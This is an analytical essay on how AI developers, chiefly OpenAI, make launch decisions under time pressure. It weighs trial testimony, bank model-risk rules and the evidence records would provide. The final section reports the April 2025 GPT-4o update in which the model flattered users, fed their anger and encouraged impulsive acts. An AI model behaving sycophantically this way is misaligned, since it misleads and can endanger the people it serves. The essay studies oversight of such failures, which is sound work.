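A deeper disagreement is whether today's models are a good guide to future ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that precautions can stop working between one model and the next, even if progress looks smooth overall. If abilities are growing exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm before responding will respond too late. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports both sides. The company did learn from deployment, but it learned that safeguards suited to earlier models had failed on this one.

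### Rivals who may be less careful

Another defence is that a delay won't make the world safer if a less careful company releases a similar model in the meantime. The public would face the same danger or a worse one, and the careful company would have lost money and influence. In the formula, competition reduces *H*, because some of the harm would happen anyway, and raises *C*.

OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its rules. Its April 2025 framework says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if the overall level of risk doesn't rise, as The Decoder notes. The chance that a rival gets more attention wouldn't meet this condition.

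To justify a hurried launch by pointing to a rival, a company needs evidence that the rival was about to release something similar and would have been less careful. It also has to explain why launching first would help, since the rival may launch anyway, leaving the public with two risky models instead of one. For GPT-4o, a fear that Google was about to release something more dangerous would have been a much better safety reason for hurrying than the date of Google's event.

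The defence is also available to every company in the race. If each one shortens its tests because the others might, they all end up with weaker tests and nobody gains a lasting lead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the contest to build human-level AI a "race towards the edge of a cliff", according to Fortune (2025). A company that really regrets the pressure should be willing to slow down if its rivals do. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him. If they follow through, neither company can cite the other as a reason to hurry, though both could still cite developers who hadn't joined them.

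### David Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's answer

The most detailed recent criticism of this way of working comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (3 October 2026). He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

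Robinson grants that trial and error served OpenAI well. But he objects that a company that finds problems by releasing products will inevitably have periodic failures, and that these grow as the models become more capable. He cites the breach of Hugging Face as an example. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the essay, adds that he builds on a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson replies that if so, the company may not get a second try.

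That is a strong argument against trial and error for catastrophic risks, since gradual release only works if people can recover from the errors. It is weaker for small, reversible faults, such as a model refusing too many harmless questions. For those, releasing the model to a limited group and watching may well be the quickest way to learn.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI says it borrows layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power, but Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

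Much of what Robinson describes sounds like a default. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that his former colleagues are smart and "try to make good choices". He also says they were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He was writing about staffing and culture, so the remark doesn't prove that anyone approved a particular launch without thought. But it makes it more plausible that well-meaning people could follow a deadline without weighing the risk. Robinson concludes that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

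OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had shelved a launch that same week, which supports his account. He also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and live monitoring.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI never stops, but it doesn't really address Robinson's complaint that staff have too little time to think before something goes wrong. Several of the improvements respond to failures that had already happened, which is the way of learning he objected to. OpenAI's 28 September proposal to require structured safety documentation before frontier training continues is closer to the advance planning he wants, but the company was still working on the rules when he left.

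## The records that would tell the two apart

David Robinson and OpenAI were both describing the company's habits from memory, and both had a position to defend. For any single launch, the documents, messages and logs made while the decision was still open may be better evidence, because the people who made them didn't yet know how the model would turn out. Ten kinds of record bear on whether somebody weighed the risk of a shortened test or testing just ended when the launch date arrived. A company can alter any of them afterwards to look better, but some take far more effort to alter than others.

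### From the test plan to the outside testers

The most useful version of the test plan is the one from before the developer set a launch date. It shows how much testing the developer thought the model needed, so comparing it with the tests the team ran shows how much was cut. For GPT-4o, it would show whether OpenAI had planned months of testing, as the Raine family's lawyers allege. An early plan can overstate the need, because teams often ask for more time than they expect to get, and it doesn't explain why a later plan was shorter. People usually revise a plan by editing the same file, often innocently, so anyone who opens it a year later finds a one-week plan that the team carried out in one week. The earlier text would still be in the version history and in any copy attached to an old email.

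Changes to the launch date show whether testing could move it. Suppose the date slipped twice, once because the servers weren't ready and once to suit a press event, but never because of a test result. That would suggest that the safety team had little power over the date. A single delay for a bad result would be good evidence that the team did have power over it. The history of changes would also nearly settle the claim that Sam Altman brought the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google. But leaders may agree on a date in conversation weeks before anyone records it, and whoever records the reason for a change can choose a harmless one, such as "readiness".

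Evaluation logs are the entries that software makes when a test runs. A good log has the name and version of the test, the start and finish times, the settings, the score and an identifier for the model checkpoint. Ideally the identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, because any change to the file produces a different code. An investigator can then check whether the tests finished before the launch and whether the team ran them on the version the public received. The investigator can't tell from the logs whether the test was any good or whether anybody read the result. A company could also make itself look better by leaving failed runs out of the copy it hands over, or by repeating a test after the launch and presenting the new score under the old name.

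Messages between a developer and its outside testers have an unusual strength because both organisations hold copies. They show when the testers got access and to which version, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether their early findings reached the developer in time. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is useful because OpenAI could have contradicted a wrong date. Only the developer's internal records would show what it did with the findings. Testers who hope to be invited to test before the next launch may also put their complaints politely, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from disclosing the messages.

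### What reached the person who decided

Reviewers normally receive a pack of results with a recommendation. The time between its arrival and the approval is the longest anyone could have spent on it. If they approved 100 pages within ten minutes, they almost certainly didn't read them properly, but a gap of three days doesn't prove that anyone did. The contents can also change later if someone corrects a figure and saves the file under the same name. This is a practical worry because OpenAI published two versions of its GPT-4o system card with different safety scores. The copy to ask for is the one attached to the message the reviewers received.

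A list of dropped tests would probably be the most useful page in the file. It shows that somebody compared the plan with the work and noticed what was missing, which a considered risk decision requires. An executive who received the list before the launch could have asked about each item. The list can't include tests that nobody thought of, and one written after the launch is likely to favour omissions that turned out not to matter. An investigator can rebuild the list by crossing every logged test off the original plan. The company would need to explain any remaining test that is missing from its own list.

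An exception is a written, approved and time-limited permission to proceed without a required step. People ask for one only when they have noticed that a required step is missing, so a genuine exception is strong evidence that the decision wasn't made purely by default. It should list the missing step, the person who approved the exception, the date by which the team will complete the step, and the protection in place until then. A company with few required steps will need few exceptions, however much it leaves untested. A company can also abuse exceptions by backdating them or, less obviously, by renewing one at every launch until the missing test is in effect no longer required.

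The go/no-go note records the final decision. It is most useful when it gives the alternatives and the reason for rejecting each, since a signed "approved" shows very little about how the risk was weighed. It is also the record that is easiest to make look better after the fact. Somebody often writes up the meeting days later and circulates the draft for comments, and by then the first users' reactions are in. Lawyers may also have reviewed the wording. The final text can be checked against earlier drafts and other people's notes from the same meeting.

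Written dissent shows that an objection existed and whom it reached. The reply matters just as much, because "Thanks, noted" is compatible with a default, while "we can't test this by Friday, so we'll switch the feature off" is a decision. A lack of written dissent is hard to interpret, because staff may have agreed or been afraid to object. Some employees put objections in writing mainly to protect themselves. An objection that names a particular untested danger, sent while there was still time to act, is much better evidence than a general complaint sent the night before.

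Finally, an approval may carry conditions for the weeks after launch, such as finishing a test within 14 days or withdrawing a feature if complaints pass a set rate. Conditions suggest that the decision-maker saw a remaining risk and meant to manage it, but they are much weaker evidence if nobody followed them up. A company could also describe its routine monitoring as a condition after the fact, so it helps to check that the task or alarm existed in its systems on launch day.

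### Why logs and calendars resist hindsight

A test log is harder to fake than a go/no-go note, which someone can improve by retyping a paragraph. Many other records have to match the log, so someone inventing a test run would have to alter the log, the billing for the chips, the stored answers and perhaps the automatic message that told colleagues the run had finished.

Hindsight affects even honest people's memories. An executive who worried vaguely about ten things before a launch will tend to remember the one that happened, or, if nothing went wrong, may remember having judged the risk to be small. An automatic start time on a test run avoids this problem because the software recorded it before anyone knew that the time would matter.

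Calendars are nearly as good as logs, because everyone invited to a meeting has a copy of the invitation, and the sender was trying to arrange the meeting rather than justify it. An invitation shows who was due to meet and when, but it doesn't prove that they met, and it gives almost no evidence of what anyone argued there.

Logs and calendars seldom contain reasons, though, and a considered decision differs from a default largely in the reasons behind it. An investigator therefore needs the notes as well, and should probably establish the dates from the logs before reading them. Suppose a note dated 10 May records that reviewers "considered the biology results", but the log shows the biology test finishing on 12 May. Either the date on the note is wrong or the reviewers considered something else, perhaps results from an earlier checkpoint.

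An administrator can still alter a log, and many companies delete old logs on a schedule. Selective disclosure is a more common problem than forgery. If a company numbers its test runs and hands over runs 1 to 40 and 46 to 60, somebody should ask about runs 41 to 45. Original files with their version histories are much better evidence than printouts, and copies from people outside the safety team are a useful cross-check.

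Companies are often more willing to give an explanation than to release logs. Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked OpenAI about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On 2 September he complained to Altman that the company's answer was "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he requested, and noted that the answer had referred him to a conference presentation. A company can have good reasons to withhold logs, since they may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Giving them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement would address much of that concern.

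### How banks handle a model they haven't finished checking

Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for years. Banks use statistical models to make decisions such as who gets a loan. Before a bank relies on a model, people who didn't build it are supposed to check that it works as intended. Sometimes the bank's business staff want to use the model before that check is complete.

For 15 years the main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. According to the copy published by the FDIC (2024), another bank regulator, a bank that can't do the necessary validation before using a model should document this, report it to users and senior management, and use other controls to make up for the uncertainty. Staff who control risk may grant temporary exceptions, but the guidance calls for checks on that power, such as a timetable for finishing the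 validation and limits on how the bank uses the model until then.

Banks' records on their models can be checked against each other, and similar records would help with AI launches. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of its models that lists any exceptions to policy, the people responsible, and the dates of completed and planned validation. Internal auditors test whether the inventory is complete and whether validation happens on time. Only approved people can change a model's code, and the system logs every change. An auditor who finds a model in use with no validation date and no exception can identify a breach without working out what anyone was thinking.

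On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) made the change for national banks the same day. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents that the regulators withdrew at the same time, including the examiners' handbook on model risk.

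The new text keeps the basic idea but is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that "an urgent business need" may make earlier use necessary. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and decide on controls such as limited use or closer monitoring. The 2011 text's example of a reason for early use was a shortage of data. An urgent business need is much closer to what happens in an AI launch, and much easier to claim. The 2011 text also warned that risk management would be ineffective without adequate documentation, while the new one says only that documentation helps, for instance in tracking exceptions.

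Banks also face less pressure to comply. The guidance is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on these models.

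Britain has a stricter version. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) treats a bank's use of a model as an exception if the proper body hasn't approved the model or nobody has validated it. For its important models, a bank should decide in advance which exceptions it would allow. Exceptions to the rules on use should be temporary and have senior management's support, and the bank should promptly report them to the people responsible. These principles took effect on 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

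Canada's regulator, OSFI, takes a similar approach in *Guideline E-23*, which covers machine-learning models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. In the accompanying letter, OSFI says that institutions may have a policy allowing "limited and specific" uses before validation is complete.

An AI developer could write a comparable exception in half a page. It might read, "We have not finished testing conversations longer than 50 turns. The team will finish by 24 June. Until then, only 5% of users will have access, and staff will review flagged conversations every day." If the exception also carried the name of an executive who could have delayed the launch and a time stamp from before the launch, it would meet most of the conditions for a considered decision.

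The comparison is limited because a bank can eventually check a credit model against loan defaults, while nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a chatbot made a lonely person worse. The 2011 guidance also states that the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk of its models. Much of the risk of an AI model falls on users and strangers, which is a reason to hold an AI developer's exception to a higher standard than a bank's.

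### What a missing record proves

If an investigator looks for a written exception and doesn't find one, that could mean that nobody weighed the risk, or that somebody did and never wrote it down. How far its absence should change the investigator's mind depends on how often a record would be missing in each case.

Imagine 200 launches with shortened testing. In 100 of them someone considered the risk, and in the other 100 the launch date decided the matter. Say that 30 of the considered launches have no written exception, along with 90 of the defaults. (The other ten defaults have a form that somebody signed without thinking.) That makes 120 launches with no exception, and the risk was considered in 30 of them, or 25%. So an investigator who began with even odds should now put the chance of a considered decision at 25%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

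1 × (0.30 ÷ 0.90) = 1/3

or one considered decision for every three defaults.

These inputs are illustrative because nobody has counted how often AI developers write exceptions. The answer changes a good deal with the company's habits and the quality of the search.

| Situation | No exception found, if considered | No exception found, if a default | Chance it was considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company seldom writes exceptions | 80% | 95% | 46% |
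| The example above | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| The same company, but the search finds only half of the exceptions that exist | 65% | 95% | 41% |
| A firm rule requires written exceptions | 5% | 60% | 8% |

A firm rule that staff know they can't launch without a written exception makes the biggest difference. Staff who have thought about the risk will then nearly always write one, so a missing exception is hard to explain innocently. A company that wants credit for its careful decisions therefore has a selfish reason to adopt such a rule. In 2021, a Delaware court made a related inference about Boeing's board, partly from what the minutes left out.

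The same rule also makes an exception form weaker evidence that anyone considered the risk, because people who haven't thought about it will still fill in the form in order to launch. With the table's figures, the rule leads to a form in 95% of considered cases and 40% of defaults, so finding a form raises the chance of a considered decision from 50% to only about 70%. In the example without the rule, the figures are 70% and 10%, and finding a form raises that chance to about 88%. Under a strict rule, an investigator therefore has to read what the form says and can't rely much on its existence.

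The effect of a missing record also depends on the starting odds. If good testimony had already convinced the investigator that there was an 80% chance of a considered decision, the missing exception in the example would lower it only to 57%. Several records may be missing for the same reason, so it isn't safe to treat them as separate pieces of evidence. A team that works mostly by talking will have no exception, no go/no-go note and no list of dropped tests, so a second gap adds little to the first. Two gaps of this strength would lower the chance from 50% to 10% only if they were independent.

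Records may be missing because someone destroyed them. In a February 2026 filing in xAI's lawsuit against it, OpenAI (2026) accused Elon Musk's companies of using disappearing messages to avoid preserving relevant material. OpenAI alleged "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). This is one side's claim in a legal dispute. More generally, automatic deletion removes the records of careful and careless decisions alike, so a missing message is weak evidence about the launch. Starting to delete messages when a lawsuit is likely, however, may be evidence of an intent to keep them out of court.

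A record that the public hasn't seen may still exist. OpenAI has not published an exception or a go/no-go note for GPT-4o, but developers rarely publish such documents even when they exist, so the lack of publication barely changes the odds. The calculation is useful only after someone with access has looked for them.

### A request list for the GPT-4o launch

OpenAI's own rules make a search for the GPT-4o records more promising than it would be at many companies. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which was in force at the time, OpenAI promised to document its reports and decisions and make them visible to the board and staff, with some redactions. The preparedness team was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board, unless one of them changed the schedule. When the group assessed a case, its chair was to forward the case to the leaders with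 possible next steps and the reasoning behind them, copying the board and the preparedness team.

If OpenAI followed these rules, several people should have copies of the relevant papers. The April 2024 report would be especially interesting, because the preparedness representative says he realised in April that time would be short. The framework let leaders make decisions without the group, and its governance rules set out no procedure for exceptions. The lack of a recorded exception would therefore mean little, but the lack of any documented decision would be a serious gap.

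The list below pairs each element of OpenAI's account, drawn from its statements to *The Washington Post* and the GPT-4o system card, with evidence for and against it. One element is the representative's statement to the Post, recorded in the Sun Journal reprint, that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. Another is OpenAI's statement in the system card that it rated the model's persuasiveness against "pre-registered thresholds", which means that staff set the pass marks before they saw the scores.

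| OpenAI's account | Record that would confirm it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One week was enough to complete the tests | The test plan from before the date was fixed, and run logs with start and finish times | Planned tests that nobody ran, or runs that finished after 13 May |
| The company made a final sweep before launch | Logs whose checkpoint identifier matches the released model | Scores from an earlier version, with no check on what had changed |
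| The representative raised the tight timing with Mira Murati and other leaders in April | Calendar entries and messages from April 2024 | No trace of the talk, although records of their other April meetings survive |
| They agreed to launch an earlier version if the tests found anything alarming | A message that names the version and defines "alarming", with that version's test results | Incomplete tests on the earlier version, no preparation to release it, or no mention of the plan before the Post began asking questions |
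| The team began dry runs a few weeks ahead | Test code and trial runs from April | Test code that first appears in the launch week |
| It booked human evaluators in several cities | Contracts, invoices and session times | Sessions that took place after the launch, or that the team cancelled for lack of time |
| It warned the Safety Advisory Group that time would be short | The warning, the results as the group received them, and the time of its recommendation | A recommendation from before the results arrived or after the launch |
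| It fixed the persuasion thresholds in advance | A dated copy of the thresholds | A change to them after the first scores came in |
| The company held back some multimedia features to continue safety work | A note from before the launch that lists the unfinished work | Messages that blame the delay on engineering alone |
| Top executives fully supported the preparedness team | The team's requests for time, staff or computing, and the replies | A refusal to allow more time, especially after someone had named an untested danger |
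| OpenAI would allow more time in future | Test plans for the next few launches | Later plans with as little time, for models that needed as much work |

The fallback plan is worth checking first because it is the best evidence that anyone considered an alternative. A message from April that named the earlier version and the results that would trigger the switch would strongly support the representative's account. If the only trace is a friendly remark like "we can always ship the old one", the plan was probably more a reassurance than a real option.

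The times in the Safety Advisory Group's row would also be hard to explain away. If the group received the results on a Friday evening for a Monday launch, it had a weekend to review them. That might have been enough for results so far below the danger thresholds, but it would lend some support to the representative's admission that the timing was "squeezed". A recommendation made before the last results came in would be much worse, because OpenAI wrote that the group reviewed the results before making its recommendation.

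OpenAI trained a research version of GPT-4o, covered only briefly in the system card, to answer dangerous questions without refusing. It used this version to measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts and novices tried to answer questions with help from the research version, the ordinary model or the internet. The training log would show which checkpoint the research version came from and when it was ready. If it came from a much earlier checkpoint than the released model, the study partly tested a different model, and reviewers should have known that.

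Outsiders may be able to obtain some of these records. A U.S. Senate (2024) letter to OpenAI, which cited the Post's report on the GPT-4o tests, asked the company for information by 13 August 2024. Courts can compel disclosure. In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give authors and news publishers internal emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. She rejected the company's confidentiality claims for most of the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The order did not concern safety testing, but the people who set the GPT-4o schedule may well have discussed it on Slack.

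A fair request would cover the period from the first proposal of a launch date to 8 August 2024, when OpenAI published the system card. It would include original files and any records that might clear the company. The weeks around the Post's story in July deserve a separate look, because anyone who rewrote a note to fit the public account would most likely have done it then.

The families' lawyers also need any plan from before 13 May 2024 to test long conversations about self-harm, and the messages that explain what happened to that plan. OpenAI's account doesn't address such testing.

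## What testimony and company accounts have revealed

Few records of the kind on that list are public for any model. Most of what outsiders know about launch decisions comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI's duties as a charity and from the company's own account of an update it had to withdraw. Leaks to reporters add a little more. Most of these episodes can only provisionally be classed as considered or default, and several must be left undetermined.

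### What the court was asked to decide

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and provided crucial funding in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, arguing that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable goals. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that he sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also wanted OpenAI returned to nonprofit status and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and continued into May.

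None of those demands required a finding that OpenAI had tested a model badly. Musk's lawyers raised safety reviews to argue that Altman had misled his colleagues and that the company had drifted from its mission. Altman answered that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman was still chief executive in November 2026, so Musk did not get him removed. But the verdict did not rule on any launch, and it doesn't support either side's version of the episodes below.

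The lawyers' aims also affected what the witnesses talked about. The reported testimony is mostly about honesty and management, with very little about test plans, dates or results.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal opinion

On 6 May the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that then reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found "misalignment" between his account and Altman's. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she made sure the board reviewed the model,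 to be safe.

Peters doesn't name the model, but an earlier deposition indicates that it was GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 from late 2023. In that deposition, on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo on Altman. Sutskever had sent the memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. One section contained an accusation that Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board, and Eddy's questions about that section concerned GPT-4 Turbo.

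Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim to the jury the day after Murati's deposition. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's account fits the claim about what Altman told others but contradicts the claim that there was no review, because she testified that the model did go through the board.

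Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour to testify about how nonprofits should be run. Schizer had to assume that Molo's facts were true and give an opinion on them. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of how a board should act is sensible, but it is not evidence of what Altman did.

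Sutskever's memo doesn't add much independent evidence either. He had believed what Murati told him, and he told Eddy that all the screenshots in that section came from her and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

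That leaves one witness, Murati, and her screenshots. The screenshots are probably stronger evidence than what she recalled in her deposition, because Sutskever put them in his memo before Altman was fired and Musk sued. If they include a message from Kwon stating the legal department's view, they could nearly settle what Altman got wrong.

The records would be less help on whether Altman lied. Murati knows first-hand only that Altman and Kwon told her different things. It is reasonable to infer that Altman was wrong, since Kwon was better placed to know what the lawyers had decided. But Altman could have misunderstood a lawyer's casual remark, or treated a tentative view as final.

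Altman testified on 12 May. He denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy in business. This general denial doesn't explain the conversation with Murati. Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggest a more specific defence, that the model did get its review and that nobody had shown Altman opposed it.

The GPT-4 Turbo episode shows how easily a required step could have been skipped. If Murati had accepted Altman's claim that the rule didn't apply, there would be no exception on record, because nobody would have thought one was needed. No one testified in the published accounts that OpenAI shortened the model's tests to meet a date, so the episode isn't an example of compressed testing.

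Her decision to insist on the review was carefully considered. Whether the decision to launch was too is unclear, because her reported testimony doesn't cover what the reviewers saw, how long they had or whether they asked for changes. A written opinion from Kwon and a dated decision from the board would provide most of the missing information.

### GPT-4 in India

In an earlier case, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to testimony from Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its preparations for very advanced AI. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

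Campbell's view that the risk was small makes her more believable, because she testified for Musk's side and could have made the incident sound worse. It also weakens any claim that the release endangered many people.

Her point about precedent is stronger than it may seem. The review was one way the two companies would have learned that the risk was small, so the low risk can't excuse skipping the review unless someone already had good evidence of it. Skipping a step without a bad result also makes it easier to skip the next one. The board could hardly control releases if one of the two companies that ran it could release a model without waiting for its decision.

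This release comes closer to a decision made by default than anything else in the trial testimony, because a required review had not taken place and no witness described anyone granting an exception. Whether it was one remains undetermined. Microsoft may have done its own checks and decided that a limited release was safe enough, and Campbell is not reported to have said that a launch date caused the omission. Microsoft's messages from the weeks before the release would be the natural place to look for evidence of how the decision was made.

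TechCrunch describes the India release as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, testified that no single action was responsible. She described a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", according to courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Both accounts can be true, but the firing is poor evidence of how seriously the directors took this release.

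### ChatGPT and a board that wasn't told

Toner also testified that she learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company had made such a big release without telling the board.

A company's directors don't normally approve each product, and OpenAI's staff may have discussed the risks carefully without telling them, so we can't determine how the company weighed the risks before the launch. The testimony does establish fairly well that the directors, who were meant to oversee Altman, didn't know a launch was coming and so could not have asked what was untested.

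Tasha McCauley, who also voted to fire Altman, told the court that the directors were not confident that the information they received let them make informed decisions. She concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly, because it is a bad idea to leave such decisions to one chief executive when the public has so much at stake.

Toner also doubted the reviews themselves. She called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, a model that went through the board in those years may not have been tested much, and even a complete record of GPT-4 Turbo's review might show that the review was rather thin.

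### Sworn memory and older documents

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, so their testimony carries some weight that an anonymous quotation lacks. But they can still misremember, and nearly everyone who testified about these launches had an interest in the outcome or a history with Altman.

| Witness | Connection to the launches | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Spoke to both Altman and Kwon about the safety board | Founded a rival AI company |
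| Ilya Sutskever | Relied on what Murati told him | Voted to fire Altman and founded a rival company, but still had a financial stake in OpenAI |
| Rosie Campbell | Worked on safety at OpenAI | Left after OpenAI disbanded her team |
| Helen Toner | Director when ChatGPT launched | Voted to fire Altman |
| Shivon Zilis | Director when ChatGPT launched | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children |
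| Sam Altman | Made the disputed statement to Murati | Defendant |

Sutskever had conflicting interests. He believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and his stake in the company had risen in value since he left, so he had little to gain from harming it.

Robertson and colleagues noted that Zilis's answers on the stand often differed slightly from those in her deposition. She now recalled messages that she had earlier said she didn't remember, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. Asked about one of her own texts to Musk, she said that she could see it but that it was "not in my neurons". By then, her testimony added little to what the documents already showed.

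TechCrunch reported that Campbell acknowledged under cross-examination that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AI at or beyond human level. Piedmont Exedra reported that she said computing power was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may well have said both, but how much she seems to have conceded depends on which report one reads.

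Accounts of Sutskever's memo also differ. The Indian outlet Republic World reported from the trial that he spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. In his 2025 deposition, he had said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots. Whether the memo is a careful record depends largely on whether he spent a long time investigating or had a long-held opinion and collected some evidence quickly.

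Murati's case is more complicated because there are so many documents. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, includes a reporter's note that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023. After a very long pause, she said, "not always". Yet when the board fired him, she pressed for his return. She exchanged 78 texts with Altman over 14 hours that weekend, and her name came first on the employees' letter threatening to leave. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thinks the documents mostly confuse Murati's story.

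They confuse Murati's story about the firing but do much less damage to her account of GPT-4 Turbo. Someone can believe both that her boss misled her and that, as she testified, removing him put the company at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her support for him in 2023 makes her slightly more credible, because it suggests that she was not simply looking for ways to get rid of him.

An older document fits her testimony better. On 30 September 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, Murati listed complaints about Altman's management, and she apparently gave him the list. She described "constant panic around our projects" and an approach of "do-everything and do it fast", under steady pressure to change priorities. She also attributed to Altman the view that "it didn't matter how we got to" a revenue target of $100 million. She wrote the list before anyone had sued, to persuade Altman to change.

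That makes it good evidence that a senior executive felt rushed by him well before the disputed launches. But the quoted passages are about projects and staff, and don't mention safety tests. They make a default at OpenAI in this period more plausible without showing that one occurred.

The trial also showed that someone may have an understandable reason for sending a disappearing message. Sutskever sent his memo to the directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo survived and became an exhibit. If it hadn't, an investigator might have blamed the company for its absence, even though one of Altman's critics had set it to disappear.

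### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's fullest account of a launch decision concerns one it admits was wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

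By OpenAI's account, the usual automated tests of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have shown whether these testers were right. It considered holding the update back on their impressions alone, but released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

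Much of this matches a considered risk decision. The people deciding heard an objection, could have kept the old version, and made their choice before they knew the result. But they did not have a clear statement of the risk. OpenAI says that staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but that the testers didn't flag it explicitly and were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company therefore considered and rejected a vague objection, largely without weighing the danger behind it.

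Nothing in the account points to a launch date as the cause, and more days of the same testing would probably not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so a longer trial measuring whether users liked the model could have made the update look even better. The update needed a different kind of test, just as the original GPT-4o needed one for long conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI then changed its rules, saying it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block the launch. These faults could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy to its launch tests and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

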